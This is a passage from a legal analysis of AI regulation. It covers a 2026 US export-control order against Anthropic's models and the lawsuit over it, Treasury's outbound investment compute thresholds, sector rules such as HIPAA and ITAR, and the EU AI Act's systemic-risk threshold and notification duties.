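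Under the text of the regulations, the deemed-export rule probably covers employees who work directly with the model weights but not users who never see them.

### What Commerce could argue

Export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign militaries, and an intelligence agency that can ask a model unlimited questions does not need the model's weights. Commerce could use this argument in two ways.

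One approach is to treat the model's answers as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Such an answer also fits the definition of a release quite well, since it is a written exchange. Commerce could argue that it has to control all access as a precaution because nobody knows in advance which prompts will produce such answers.

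Harvard Law Review replies that the letter targeted the models and did not mention individual answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet are only potential access. The precautionary argument is also too broad, because it would require a licence for a recipe or a translation in case the next request is for attack code. The Cato Institute makes a broader criticism, quoting Khawam and Schnabel's view that export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties".

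The other argument relies on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model by collecting enough of its answers, Commerce could argue that access gradually releases the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison works well for users inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is still an export. For users abroad, the better reply is that the model never left the server. Distillation also takes a great many prompts, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use more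 easily than a ban on someone who asks one question.

Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights, a possible one for controlling certain answers, and a weak one for controlling all access. Rozenshtein took a view more favorable to the government than the Harvard essay's and called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, before the letter became public.

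### The exception for published software

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, but the exclusion does not cover Mythos 5, which only selected partners had received.

Whether the exception for published software covers Fable 5 is a harder question, but Commerce would still have the stronger argument, because the exception depends on users being free to pass the software on. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them could download it or give a copy to anyone else. If publishing a model means publishing its weights, Anthropic had not done so. Anthropic could respond that if answering prompts releases the model, as Commerce's own theory holds, it had been releasing Fable 5 to the general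 public for three days before the letter arrived.

### The lawsuit and the critics

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026).

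Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials". The protection for such materials comes from the emergency powers law behind most sanctions, so it is less useful against an order based on export law. It would have been a bigger obstacle if the Treasury Department had tried to impose the same ban through sanctions.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to its own lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to cite.

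R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to mandatory preclearance, which the voluntary testing order of 2 June had disclaimed. Commerce recalled models that were already on sale, so this was not strictly preclearance. But the effect on the next launch may be similar, since a developer that fears a recall will want the government's agreement first. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without receiving a letter.

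Anthropic's cooperation with the government did not prevent the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Egan could not explain why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. He noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, which was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply chain risk.

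### A developer below every compute threshold

The order did not depend on how many operations Anthropic had used. Section 744.22 covers "any item subject to the EAR", and section 4817 has no compute threshold. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, below every training threshold in the American, European and Korean rules. If such a model were unusually good at breaking into computers, Commerce could send its developer the same letter.

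A developer that had already published its weights for anyone to download would have a much better defence under section 734.7. The letters are therefore most useful against closed models, even though the government could still act through those models' developers if something went wrong, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main control list, with technical parameters so that developers know which models concern the agency. The parameters would not have to include compute, and a test of cyber ability would fit the concern behind the June letter better than a compute threshold.

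Until a standard is published, a developer can limit the damage from a letter. If it can verify which customers are US persons, it may be able to keep serving them instead of withdrawing the model worldwide. Its contracts should specify what happens to payments and service guarantees if the government orders a suspension. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to find every internal tool that uses a frontier model, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model, and to check whether foreign staff can access each one.

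### Foreign staff who work on the weights

A letter about a model still in training could stop much of the work on it. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, during training. If a letter covered those weights, the company would probably need a licence before a foreign engineer could open a checkpoint, even in California. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted most permanent employees of American companies. The June letter had no such exemption, and Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for one.

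Rozenshtein warned that restricting access to the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. The restriction could also be expensive, because a cluster of 30,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $1.4 million for each day that a training run has to pause.

A foreign engineer who has a password but never opens the files has only potential access, which BIS does not treat as a release. A developer should therefore log who opens each checkpoint and be able to cut off individual employees' access without stopping the run. It should also record each foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, because a deemed export counts as going to that country. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. That difference would matter under a letter limited to China, though it would not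 have mattered under the June letter, which applied worldwide.

Removing every non-citizen from the training team would be a mistake. Green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum are US persons under the EAR, and excluding them could violate the federal ban on citizenship discrimination in employment.

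## Investment rules and sector rules that can reach a training run

Since the export control on model weights ended in November 2026, only one federal rule in force appears to count training operations. The Treasury Department uses it to limit American investment in Chinese technology companies. Other federal rules can cover a training run of any size because of the data it uses, the purpose of the model or the customer who pays for it.

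### What Americans may not finance

The investment rule is Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) contains its text and the reasons for it. The compute thresholds apply to a Chinese company that develops an AI system:

- Above 10^25 operations, Americans may not invest in the company.
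- Above 10^24 operations, they may not invest if the training used "primarily biological sequence data".
- Above 10^23 operations, they may invest but must notify Treasury.

China here includes Hong Kong and Macau, and the current rule covers no other country.

The rule also covers some AI systems because of their intended use, regardless of how much compute they involve. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They must notify Treasury of an investment if the company intends its system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots. If the company is on one of several government blacklists, such as BIS's Entity List, a deal that would normally need only a notification is prohibited.

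The biological threshold is ten times higher than the one in the revoked Executive Order 14110, but current models can still reach it. Evo 2, an American model of DNA released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion bases, each of which is one token:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

If a Chinese company had trained the same model, Americans could not buy shares in it. The rule does not define "primarily", so it is hard to classify a model trained on equal amounts of DNA and scientific text. Between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, the classification determines whether an investment is illegal or only needs a notification.

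Several commenters asked Treasury to set the main prohibition at 10^26 operations, to match the executive order. Treasury chose lower thresholds because it wanted to cover existing Chinese models. It settled on 10^23 for notifications after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models that would include. An investment ban that started above nearly every model in use, as a safety law reasonably can, would have had little immediate effect.

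### Who has to comply

The rule places duties on the investor and none on the Chinese developer. It applies to the same people and organisations as the 2024 reporting proposal, including anyone in the United States and Americans living abroad. An American parent company must also notify Treasury of its foreign subsidiaries' notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. An American executive at a foreign company may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American, but can comply by taking no part in the decision.

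Covered deals include buying shares, making a loan that can convert into shares, and forming a joint venture. Exceptions include publicly traded shares and stakes of up to $2 million as a passive partner in an investment fund. The rule generally does not cover technology licences or consulting contracts, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The export rules therefore normally govern renting computing power to a Chinese developer.

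The rule can apply to an American AI developer that doesn't consider itself an investor. It covers joint ventures with Chinese companies "wherever located", so it prohibits the developer from forming one in Singapore to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Setting up a Chinese subsidiary to train a model above 10^23 operations can also require a notification, though some transactions within a corporate group are exempt.

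The rule can also stop American investors from funding a developer in the United States. A company counts as Chinese if Chinese citizens who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents together hold at least half of its equity, its votes or its board's voting power. Suppose three Chinese founders on work visas own 55 per cent of a San Francisco start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. An American venture fund may not buy its shares. If a founder with a 10 per cent stake gets a green card, the counted share of equity falls to 45 per cent and the fund may invest, provided that the counted shares of the votes and the board's voting power are also below half.

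Treasury does not approve individual deals in advance, although an investor can ask for an exemption in the national interest. The investor must decide whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. For a notifiable deal, the investor must file within 30 days of completion and keep the records for ten years. Treasury acknowledges receipt but does not confirm that the investor classified the deal correctly. The maximum civil penalty in December 2024 was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Treasury can also force the investor to sell its stake in a prohibited deal and refer criminal violations to the Attorney General.

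### How an investor can learn a target's compute

Most of these duties depend on what the investor knows. As under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. It also includes having reason to know it, so Treasury can treat an investor as knowing whatever a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. Treasury considers the questions the investor asked, the contractual promises the investor obtained or sought, and the public and private information the investor checked. Evasive answers count as a warning sign.

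The rule gives no method for calculating compute. The simplest approach is to ask the company how many parameters and training tokens it used, and then check the result against its chips and cloud bills. DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for an outsider to do this. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

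6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The hardware figures are consistent with that result. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed about 10^25 operations in that time, so the estimate implies that they ran at about a third of that speed, which is plausible. On compute alone, investing in V3's developer would have required a notification. An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the formula would have got 6 × 10^25 operations and concluded that the deal was illegal.

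Few start-ups publish these details, so an investor can ask the target to state in the contract how much compute each of its models used, how it calculated the total, and what larger runs it plans. If the target refuses, Treasury may later count the refusal against the investor. Chinese law or confidentiality rules can prevent a company from answering. Commenters raised this problem, but Treasury kept the standard. An investor who cannot get a reliable figure should consider abandoning the deal, because notifying Treasury does not make a prohibited deal lawful.

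The target's plans matter because the rule's definition of "develop" includes design work before a product is finished. The compute test refers to a system that "is trained" with more than a certain number of operations, so a company that has only designed a larger model may not yet meet it. However, the rule's definition of knowledge covers highly probable future events. If the company promises in an investor presentation to carry out a run of 4 × 10^25 operations next spring, it would be risky to rely on the present tense of "is trained".

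If an investor gains actual knowledge after closing that a deal would have been prohibited or notifiable, it must tell Treasury within 30 days, even if it made a proper inquiry beforehand. It has not necessarily broken the prohibition, since that depends on what it knew or should have known at the time of the deal.

### Investing in companies that fine-tune models

Many Chinese start-ups build on other companies' open-weight models. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations and a start-up added 10^22, it is unclear whether the start-up has developed a system above the threshold.

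The better reading of California's SB 53 is that the start-up is not a frontier developer, because its definition depends on how much compute "the person" used. Part 850 has no such wording and covers a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations. Substantially modifying someone else's model counts as development, and Treasury gives removing a model's safeguards as an example.

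The rule exempts fine-tuning for a company's own internal, non-commercial use, unless the purpose is military or otherwise sensitive. This suggests, though not conclusively, that fine-tuning for sale can count. The exemption also applies to the purpose tests, so it would have some effect even if the original compute never counted. An investor should still include the original operations unless counsel advises otherwise.

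The rule treats a company that builds an app on an existing model as having developed a model only if the company makes substantial changes to the underlying model itself.

### The 2025 statute and the proposed ban

Part 850 came from a presidential order, which a later president could have revoked. Congress has since given the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. According to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), the Act authorises $150 million for the programme in each of two fiscal years, so Treasury may soon have more staff to look for violations.

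The Act extends the restrictions to more countries, including Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). It also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three sectors in the original programme. The Act itself sets no compute threshold. It leaves the technical parameters to the Treasury Secretary (Treasury, *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, 2026). Investors must notify Treasury of deals in these sectors that fall below the level for a prohibition, unless the rules specifically exclude those deals (Arnold & Porter, *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime*, 2025).

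Treasury must issue new rules by 13 March 2027. The existing rules remain in effect until it does, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, so the current thresholds would stay in place if Treasury missed the deadline.

On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed to drop the compute thresholds from its outbound investment rules. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the draft, Part 851, would ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the draft calls a "super intelligence system". The definition would cover anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots and drones, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Rhodium Group attributes the change to rapid AI progress,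 which makes it hard for any single benchmark to identify advanced models.

A flat ban on AI investment in China would spare investors from estimating compute, but it would also prohibit buying a stake in a Chinese company that trains a small program to find scratches on car doors. Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector in 2024 but decided against it because it expected significantly greater economic effects. The current thresholds have at least let Americans keep investing in small commercial systems while Treasury collected information about larger ones.

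That information has been sparse. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposal itself, reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. In 2024 Treasury had estimated 318 a year, or about 560 over that period. The estimate may have been too high, because Treasury had tripled the number of deals in its data to allow for those it could not see. Investors may also have avoided Chinese AI or failed to file. Treasury says it has been monitoring unreported or potentially prohibited investments.

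Comments on the proposal are due on 7 December 2026, and Treasury can still change it. Wiseman and Tang report that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. This minimum may apply to notifications but not to prohibited deals, so an investor would need to check the proposal's text before relying on it.

Under the current rule, a transaction's completion date determines whether it is covered, regardless of when the parties signed. If the new rule works the same way, an American who agrees in January to buy part of a small Chinese AI company could find that the purchase has become illegal before it closes. The contract can let the investor withdraw if the law changes. The proposal keeps Part 850, including its current thresholds, in effect for transactions made while it applied.

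### The last federal training threshold

The only other training-compute threshold still in the federal regulations in 2026 appears to have been the one for exporting model weights. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the Federal Register citation for the document that removed it.

If Treasury adopts its proposal unchanged, no federal rule will apply a training-compute threshold to new transactions. American developers would then face such thresholds only under state and foreign law, unless Congress or an agency created a new one.

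### Sector rules that apply at any scale

None of the main federal sector rules on health, personal data, defence, nuclear technology, banking or medical devices sets a training-compute threshold. A developer can violate them with a model trained using 10^20 operations as easily as with one trained using 10^26. Some duties begin when a developer first handles the data, and others only when somebody uses the finished model.

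| Rules | What triggers them | Main duty during training | Main duty on release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Patient records from a hospital, insurer or their contractor | Have a permitted basis for using the records | Prevent answers from revealing patients' information |
| Data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202 | Access to Americans' bulk personal data from certain countries | Block or secure that access | Avoid selling access to a model that can reproduce the data |
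| Arms regulations (ITAR) | Technical data about weapons and other military items | Get a licence before a foreigner receives the data | Get a licence before answers give a foreigner such data |
| Nuclear rules | Nuclear technology or secret nuclear data | Get authorisation for foreign access; keep secret data on approved systems | Apply the same limits to the model's answers |
| Bank supervisors' guidance | A bank's use of a model | Document the data and design | Validate the model and monitor its results |
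| Medical-device rules | A medical purpose | Control and document development | Get any required clearance or approval; report serious problems |
| Defence contracts | The contract's terms | Protect controlled information and report breaches | Meet the contract's terms on testing and use |

### Health records and bulk personal data

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health plans, most hospitals and doctors, and contractors that handle patient records for them. If a person pastes their own blood test into a consumer chatbot, the developer does not come under HIPAA merely by training on the conversation, though other privacy and consumer-protection laws may apply.

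Suppose a hospital hires a developer to fine-tune a model on 500,000 patient notes so that it can summarise them. With a suitable contract, the developer may use the notes for that job. But to train its own commercial model on them, it would normally need each patient's written authorisation, a waiver from a research review board, or records that no longer identify anyone.

HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify records. The developer can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, provided it does not know that the rest could still identify someone, or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Doctors' notes are hard to de-identify because a rare disease mentioned alongside a patient's job can identify the patient without a name. A contractor also needs the hospital's permission to de-identify records for its own purposes.

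The health department proposed stricter security rules in January 2025. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down most of the special protections for reproductive health records that the department had added in 2024. A HIPAA privacy rule followed in November 2026. Before relying on any of these routes, counsel should check the rule's status, start dates and effect on existing contracts.

The Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has been in force since April 2025 and covers bulk personal data even if a company has anonymised or encrypted it. The rule limits access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, by companies tied to them, and by certain individuals who live or work there. Health or financial records count as bulk if they cover more than 10,000 Americans, and human genomic data if it covers more than 100.

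A developer that trains on 50,000 de-identified health records in Texas with no foreign access does not trigger the rule. If it hires a company in Shanghai to label those records, it must first meet federal security requirements that limit what the contractor can see. If the records include 150 human genomes and the contractor can access them, the arrangement is generally prohibited. HIPAA might permit all of this, so a developer that has confirmed it complies with HIPAA must still check where the people working on the data are located.

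The rule can also apply after training. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company sells its parent access to a chatbot that can reproduce personal health data from its training set. The rule treats this as a prohibited sale of the data. Developers should therefore test whether a model has memorised such data before offering it to customers in the listed countries.

Since October 2025, companies that rely on the security requirements have also needed a written compliance programme and yearly audits.

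### Weapons and nuclear technology

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data for items on the US Munitions List, which the State Department last revised substantially in 2025. Technical data includes unpublished information needed to design, build or repair a weapon. A developer needs no export licence to train a model on this data inside the United States if only US persons can see the data.

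If a developer fine-tunes a model on missile-guidance documents, letting a foreign engineer open the files counts as an export under ITAR, even in California. ITAR is stricter about nationality than the ordinary export rules, because it counts every citizenship a person has ever held. A Canadian engineer who once held Chinese citizenship would count as Chinese too, and State Department policy is to refuse licences for China.

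ITAR lets companies store properly encrypted data abroad without a licence, subject to conditions. This is unlikely to help with a training run on a foreign cluster, because the chips have to process the data unencrypted. ITAR was not written with language models in mind, but if a model can reproduce the guidance documents, its developer should treat the finished weights as technical data.

The Energy Department's rules in 10 CFR Part 810 require authorisation to share unpublished civilian nuclear technology with foreigners or to assist foreign nuclear programmes. A general authorisation covers many countries, so working with a British reactor company is usually simpler than working with a Chinese one. A developer that trains a model on unpublished reactor designs would normally need specific approval to give a Chinese citizen on a work visa access to those designs.

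The Atomic Energy Act is even stricter about "Restricted Data", which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and some uses of that material to produce energy. This information is classified from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. A developer may train on it only with cleared staff and approved systems.

Under this principle, if a model trained entirely on public text worked out an undisclosed feature of a nuclear weapon, its answer could be Restricted Data. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author said was based on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the case left little guidance on how far the principle goes. A developer that wants to test a model for this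 ability should arrange the test with the Energy Department first, because the results could be secret.

### Banks, medical devices and defence contracts

Bank supervisors rely mainly on guidance for managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The basic approach dates from 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to document how they build models, have independent reviewers check them, and monitor the results. The guidance is not binding law, but examiners can criticise a bank whose practices they consider unsafe.

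If a bank fine-tunes a model to assess loan applications, it should record where the training data came from and why it is suitable, and have someone outside the development team test the model. An AI company that sells the model to the bank has no direct duty under this guidance. The bank will still ask the company for documentation, because it remains responsible for the models it buys. Once the bank uses the model, fair-lending law also requires the bank to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

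In October 2025, the Comptroller's office told smaller banks they could base the frequency and depth of these checks on their risks, and said it was considering broader changes. Counsel should confirm which version of the guidance now applies and whether it covers generative models.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with exceptions for some tools that support a doctor's own judgement. The agency revised its guidance on those exceptions in January 2026. Marketing a general model as a skin cancer detector would probably make it a device, but a user asking it about a rash does not.

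The maker needs any required clearance or approval only before selling the device, but it has to prepare during training. A company building a skin-cancer detector must document its design decisions and show that the device works for the intended patients. If it loses track of which images it trained on, it may be unable to prove that its test images weren't among them. A revised quality regulation for device makers took effect in February 2026. Retraining can require another FDA review unless the agency has already approved a plan for that kind of change.

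Defence contracts can impose stricter conditions than any of these rules. When a contract involves controlled but unclassified military information, the standard terms require the contractor to follow federal security standards and report a cyber incident within 72 hours. If a developer trains a maintenance model on Air Force repair logs marked as controlled, for example, any cloud provider that stores the logs must also meet federal security requirements, which limits the developer's choice of cluster.

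The Pentagon began adding cybersecurity certification requirements to new contracts in November 2025. It scheduled the next phase, which involves more assessments by outside auditors, for 10 November 2026. A developer bidding for such work may need certification before it wins the contract. It should also check whether the certification must cover its training cluster, since moving a run to another cluster halfway through is expensive.

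## The European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea both apply training-compute thresholds to foreign developers that serve their markets, so an American company can have duties under either law for a model it trained entirely in the United States. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold to this category. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, and a model above it must also meet other conditions before its developer has duties.

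### The two EU thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition sets no compute threshold, but under its guidelines the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 operations.

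The threshold of 10^23 operations is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text, because it can perform only that task. An unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still qualify as general-purpose.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have much greater obligations than providers of other general-purpose models. A model has this status if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text).

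### Counting synthetic data and later training

For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including:

- pretraining, fine-tuning and other later training;
- generating synthetic data (text or other data that a model produces for training), unless the data is publicly accessible;
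- the training behind any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from.

The developer can leave safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of "reward models", which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, out of its compute count. It can also leave out the training of a larger model that it distils into a smaller one. The AI Diffusion Rule sometimes counted that training.

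Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Some of those tokens are practice problems written by another of its models, which has 200 billion parameters. That model wrote 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training:

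2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24

Reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10^24:

7.8 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 = 1.13 × 10^25

The model is over the threshold only because the guidelines count all the text generated, including the text the developer discarded. The rationale is that the developer had to produce the bad samples to find the good ones. If only the text it kept had counted, the total would have been 9.5 × 10^24.

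The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model, so compute used after release still counts, and an update can take an older model over the threshold.

### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies are expected to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, because they allocate chips well in advance. If the developer in the example had planned all three stages from the beginning, it would have had to notify the Commission before training started. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only later, the two weeks would start when it knew the extra training would take the model over the threshold.

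The notice has to give the estimate to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10^25, and explain how the developer reached it.

### Disputing the presumption

The developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results (or forecasts, if the model is unfinished), and the guidelines advise adding details of the architecture and training data. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because it regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists.

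The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice. A new model just above 10^25 operations that scores far below them therefore has a reasonable case, and the case for such a model gets stronger each year as the most advanced models improve. The developer must meet all the duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end then, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

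A model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission may since have fallen far behind. Article 52 gives that developer no express right to ask for a new decision, although it gives this right to developers whose models the Commission designated on its own initiative.

### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include test results, the number of users, and the model's access to tools. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if there are new reasons for one.

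If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can also designate the model and fine the developer for the failure. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models developers have notified the Commission about, or whether anyone has successfully disputed the presumption.

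### Modifying another company's model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own duties, only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example, a third is about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. A bank that fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute, has no duties as a model provider. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

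If the company cannot determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. If the original model did not have systemic risk, the new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification.

This is clearer than the American state laws, which don't settle whose operations count when a model is fine-tuned, but it still leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold. Because the modification used only 31 per cent as much compute as the original training, neither company has to treat the result as a model with systemic risk under the one-third rule. The Commission could respond that a third is only an indication and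 that the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
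- appoint a representative in the EU, if it is based elsewhere.

A provider that releases a model, including its weights, under an open licence has to meet only the copyright and data-summary duties. A licence does not qualify if it bars commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemption never applies to models with systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks throughout their life, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, considers theft of the weights a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California counts it only if someone is.

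Most developers use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a developer that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for that subject. A company that does not sign has to explain how its own methods meet the Act and can expect more requests for information. Following the Code can reduce a fine, but only formal EU technical standards can create a legal presumption of compliance. Most of the relevant providers had signed by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, PPC Land reported.

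### Fines and the first four months of enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

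The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €50 million, it is €15 million, or 30 per cent of turnover. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must hear the company's side first. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

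On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. A misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider so far, and says it prefers to start with technical discussions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

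### The 2026 amendments and the pressure to change the threshold

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation's delays apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on how people use AI, for example in hiring. The consolidated text still has the 10^25 threshold, the two-week notice and the 3 per cent fine.

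The main change for model developers is who supervises their products. If a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office is now solely responsible for overseeing the chatbot as well, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without another amendment. Article 51 requires it to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks. It would do either through a "delegated act", which the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have at least three months to veto, so developers should have advance notice of any change.

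France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, in an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later it had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). No change appears to have followed. A developer planning a run between 10^25 and 10^26 operations should check the threshold again before starting, because an increase would be most likely to exclude runs in that range.

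### When an American developer comes under the Act

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they trained the model. Offering the model there through a website, app, download or programming interface counts, even if it is free.

The guidelines also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An American insurer that used its own unreleased model to decide claims from French customers could therefore be a provider.

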